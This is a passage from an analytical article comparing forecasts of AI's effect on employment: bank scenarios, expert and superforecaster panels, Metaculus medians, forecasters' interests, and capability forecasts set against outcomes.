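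The spending estimate comes from asking how the data centres could pay for themselves. *Inflation, a fragmented world and the next phase of AI* (J.P. Morgan Wealth Management, 2026) estimates that customers would have to spend $2.9 trillion a year in the early 2030s to cover the cost of the capacity projected for the end of 2029, and that businesses, consumers and governments might spend $3.6 trillion. In a video for investors, J.P. Morgan Private Bank lists "potential labor displacement" as part of the corporate share. So the 24 million largely reflects how much labour AI might have to replace for the investment to pay off. If companies don't buy that much AI, investors will lose money and the jobs will stay. The bank calls the scenario illustrative and thinks AI is more likely to change jobs than eliminate them, which a headline about a warning doesn't convey.

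### Panels of economists and AI experts

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with exceptional records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, then estimated how likely an expert panel was to pick each as the best match for reality.

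In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, as cheaply and reliably as people. That is close to Douglas's drop-in worker for several occupations at once, though the scenario also includes capable robots. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and the superforecasters 12.6%. The economists thought moderate progress most likely, at 47.4%.

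Their forecasts for employment barely depended on the scenario. The economists' median forecast was that labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 61% at the start of 2030. They expected 61.5% if progress was slow and 59.3% if it was rapid, a difference of about 6 million people among today's 270 million American adults. Someone who loses a job and keeps looking still counts as participating, so the number without work could be higher.

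Even with rapid AI progress, the economists expected white-collar workers to make up about the same share of the labour force in 2030 as in 2025, around a fifth. They expected only modest economic growth, most often because they thought adoption would be slow, as it was with electricity. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. A better model might therefore do little to settle the argument about jobs.

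The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks a fixed group of experts for new forecasts each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median forecast among the panel's 339 members was for AI to assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% by 2030. The exact question, reproduced in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, asks what share of hours a future version of the St. Louis Fed's study, or a similar one, will estimate "as assisted by generative AI".

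Summaries can easily lose the wording of such questions. The panel's organisers first reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. They corrected this after criticism, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) gives the corrected version, that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that progress was rapid. An expert could be certain that 23% will say this and still think there is almost no chance of rapid progress.

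Small differences in a question can also shift the answer by decades. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to outperform people at every task was 2047. Researchers in the same survey who were asked about every occupation instead gave 2116, even though an AI that is better at every task could also do every job. Both forecasts assume that scientific work continues without serious disruption.

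### What the prediction platforms expect

Anyone can submit a forecast on Metaculus, and the site combines these forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts of the percentage change in US employment since 2025. The table gives the medians on 5 December 2026.

| Change since 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US employment | 0% | −0.9% | −2.2% |
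| Software developers | −1.4% | −6.7% | −10.4% |
| Financial specialists | −0.4% | −3.3% | −9.7% |
| Designers | −1.6% | −4.9% | −7.9% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | Not asked | −0.5% | −5.2% |

The medians come with a lot of uncertainty. For software developers in 2030, the forecasters see a one-in-four chance of a fall of more than 22% and a one-in-four chance of growth above 5%. They expect 9.5% unemployment among new graduates by then.

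These forecasts have become milder during a year of fast AI progress. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported a first-round forecast of a 17.2% decline in the most exposed occupations by 2035. Forecasters now expect the largest declines among developers, financial specialists and sales representatives, averaging 9.6% across the three. Some of the change may come from new people joining, since only 45 to 61 forecasters have answered each of these questions. But it suggests that seeing better models hasn't been enough to convince forecasters that large job losses are coming.

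Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* covers jobs lost to AI and other automation, while the Metaculus forecast covers total employment, which also includes the new jobs firms create. The two could therefore both be right, even though Forrester's looks much gloomier.

### Which forecasts allow for a stall

| Forecaster | Prediction | By when | Grounds | AI progress assumed |
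|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | Capability: human level on most professional tasks | February–August 2027 | Insider's judgement | Continues |
| Legg | Capability: 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | Insider's judgement | Continues |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Capability: 14% chance of rapid progress | End of 2030 | Judgement of three scenarios | Each person's own estimate |
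| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Capability: better than people at every task | 2047 | Researchers' judgement | Continues |
| Murphy and colleagues | Adoption: AI assists 18% of US work hours | 2030 | Experts' judgement of a survey trend | Each person's own estimate |
| Amodei | Displacement: up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2026–May 2030 | Insider's judgement | Continues |
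| J.P. Morgan Wealth Management | Displacement: 24 million jobs worldwide | Five years | Possible spending on AI | Enough to justify the spending |
| Forrester | Displacement: 6% of US jobs | 2030 | Consultancy's estimate | Not stated |
| Metaculus | Displacement: US employment down 0.9% | 2030 | Combined forecasts | Each person's own estimate |
| Metaculus, stall question | US employment up 0.9% | 2030 | Combined forecasts | Stays at about the 2026 level |

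None of these forecasters considers a stall in algorithms alone. The Metaculus question in the last row comes closest, but it concerns AI as a whole staying at roughly its 2026 level, whereas in Douglas's stall AI would still improve, but more slowly. The question is therefore more relevant to Bricken's words "totally stalls" than to Douglas's claim.

If AI models stopped improving, forecasters would expect US employment to be 0.9% higher in 2030 than in 2025, instead of 0.9% lower, a difference of about 3 million jobs. One of the professional forecasters Metaculus pays to explain their reasoning expects the effects in that case to be mostly "wide and shallow", because people would get more out of existing models through better scaffolds and the labour market would have time to adjust.

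Others doubt that the effect would be so mild. One argument listed under Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* is that models could keep getting cheaper to run even if their abilities stalled. In a few years, a model as good as Claude Opus 4.6 might run for hours very cheaply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow about 3.1% over ten years, while the forecast for 2035 if AI stalls is only 0.7%. If AI caused the whole 2.4-point shortfall, the models of 2026 would account for nearly half of the 5.3 points between the Bureau's projection and the main forecast. But some of the shortfall surely has other causes, since forecasters also mention low immigration and an ageing population.

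A stall could also destroy jobs by causing a crash in technology shares. Forecasters on the stall question raise this possibility, and on Metaculus' *US employment change vs 2025 given stagnant AI funding?* they compare a funding slump to the end of the dot-com boom. The forecast for a stall therefore reflects both fewer job losses to automation and a higher risk of recession.

### Who makes the forecasts

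Heads of AI companies know about models they haven't released, but telling employers that AI will soon do their staff's work also helps them sell it. Sales can't be Amodei's only motive, because warning of mass unemployment invites regulation. Shumer sells AI products too, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Kahn that Shumer's essay was "weaponized hype". But Marcus is one of the best-known sceptics of language models and has a reputation to defend, and Kahn had already published a book with his own timetable. Forrester, which expects work to stay largely human until 2030, sells employers advice on investing in their staff.

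Panels reduce the influence of these interests, but their members still aren't typical. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. It took about eight hours, so people with a strong interest in AI were probably more likely to finish it, even though it paid $100 an hour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes the participants as leading economists, but only two of the 69 were among the well-known economists the researchers had set out to recruit. The rest were mostly specialists in AI, growth or technology, and the respondents were younger and had fewer publications in top journals than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on the dangers of AI, paid for the study.

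Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer and stake no money. They compete on accuracy for rankings and some cash prizes. Metaculus has a good record on shorter-term questions, but acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee accuracy on questions that run to 2035.

### Capability forecasts that were too low

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the best model's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The leading model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

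In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

Nobody can say how close the new figure is, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure beyond 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in spring, which was already above Cotra's 20th percentile. The result that changed her mind was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Models have improved so much since then that her January median was very probably too low.

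Cotra also argued that long projects may be easier for AI than their length suggests, because most break down into shorter tasks. If agents could consistently do 80 hours of work, some could act as managers and divide a year-long project among the rest. She doubted this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. In January she gave AI a 10% chance of doing all AI research without people by the end of 2026. It hasn't done so, which is the outcome she thought more likely.

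The economists may have been too cautious about software as well. In Karger and colleagues' slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Mythos Preview succeeded on about half of METR's 16-hour tasks more than four years earlier. METR's tasks are tidier than paid jobs, but the 38.6% chance the economists gave to slow progress now looks too high, at least for programming. Erdil's old revenue forecasts and Greenblatt's estimate of how much AI would speed up research were also too low.

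Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. On one benchmark covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, models scored about 80%, less than forecasters had predicted. Faulty questions probably don't explain the shortfall, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, so short-term benchmark results partly test their longer-term forecasts.

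FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked when well-known forecasters expect most mental work to be automated. Most of those who changed their dates during 2025, including Amodei, moved them later, but everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. When so many forecasters change direction together, they are probably reacting to the same few model releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

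### Job forecasts that were too high

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Ten years later, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Is AI really driving an increase in layoffs?*, radiologists are in greater demand than ever. Hospitals use AI alongside radiologists because mistakes have serious consequences and rules are strict. Efficiency gains have also increased demand for scans.

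Radiologists are a less reassuring example for other office workers, because they are licensed doctors and the AI Hinton had in mind could only read images. A drop-in AI worker would also write the report, answer questions about it and deal with the paperwork.

Economic forecasters have been too gloomy over much shorter periods. The average member of a panel surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expected US unemployment of 4.37% in December 2026. The rate was 4% in November, and the most optimistic quarter of the panel didn't expect it to get close to that level until mid-2027. The executives in McKinsey's survey made a similar mistake about their own workforces.

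The adoption forecast from LEAP has done better. AI assisted 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026, almost exactly on a straight line between the panel's figures of 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. The panel's forecast of 18% for 2030 is harder to reach. If the share keeps rising by about 1.3 percentage points a year, as it has since late 2024, it will be about 11% in mid-2030. If it instead keeps growing by 28% a year, it will be about 17%.

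Amodei's early date, May 2026, passed without anything like the losses he described, but his forecast runs until May 2030. ADP data on young workers in exposed jobs offer a rough test of whether jobs are disappearing as fast as he predicted. Between July 2025 and June 2026, these workers' employment fell from 85% to 81% of what it would have been if it had kept up with employment among young people in other jobs. Even if AI caused all of that fall, the rate was about 5% a year. For half of the jobs that existed in mid-2025 to be gone by May 2030, the number would have to fall by about 15% a year from June 2026, three times as fast.
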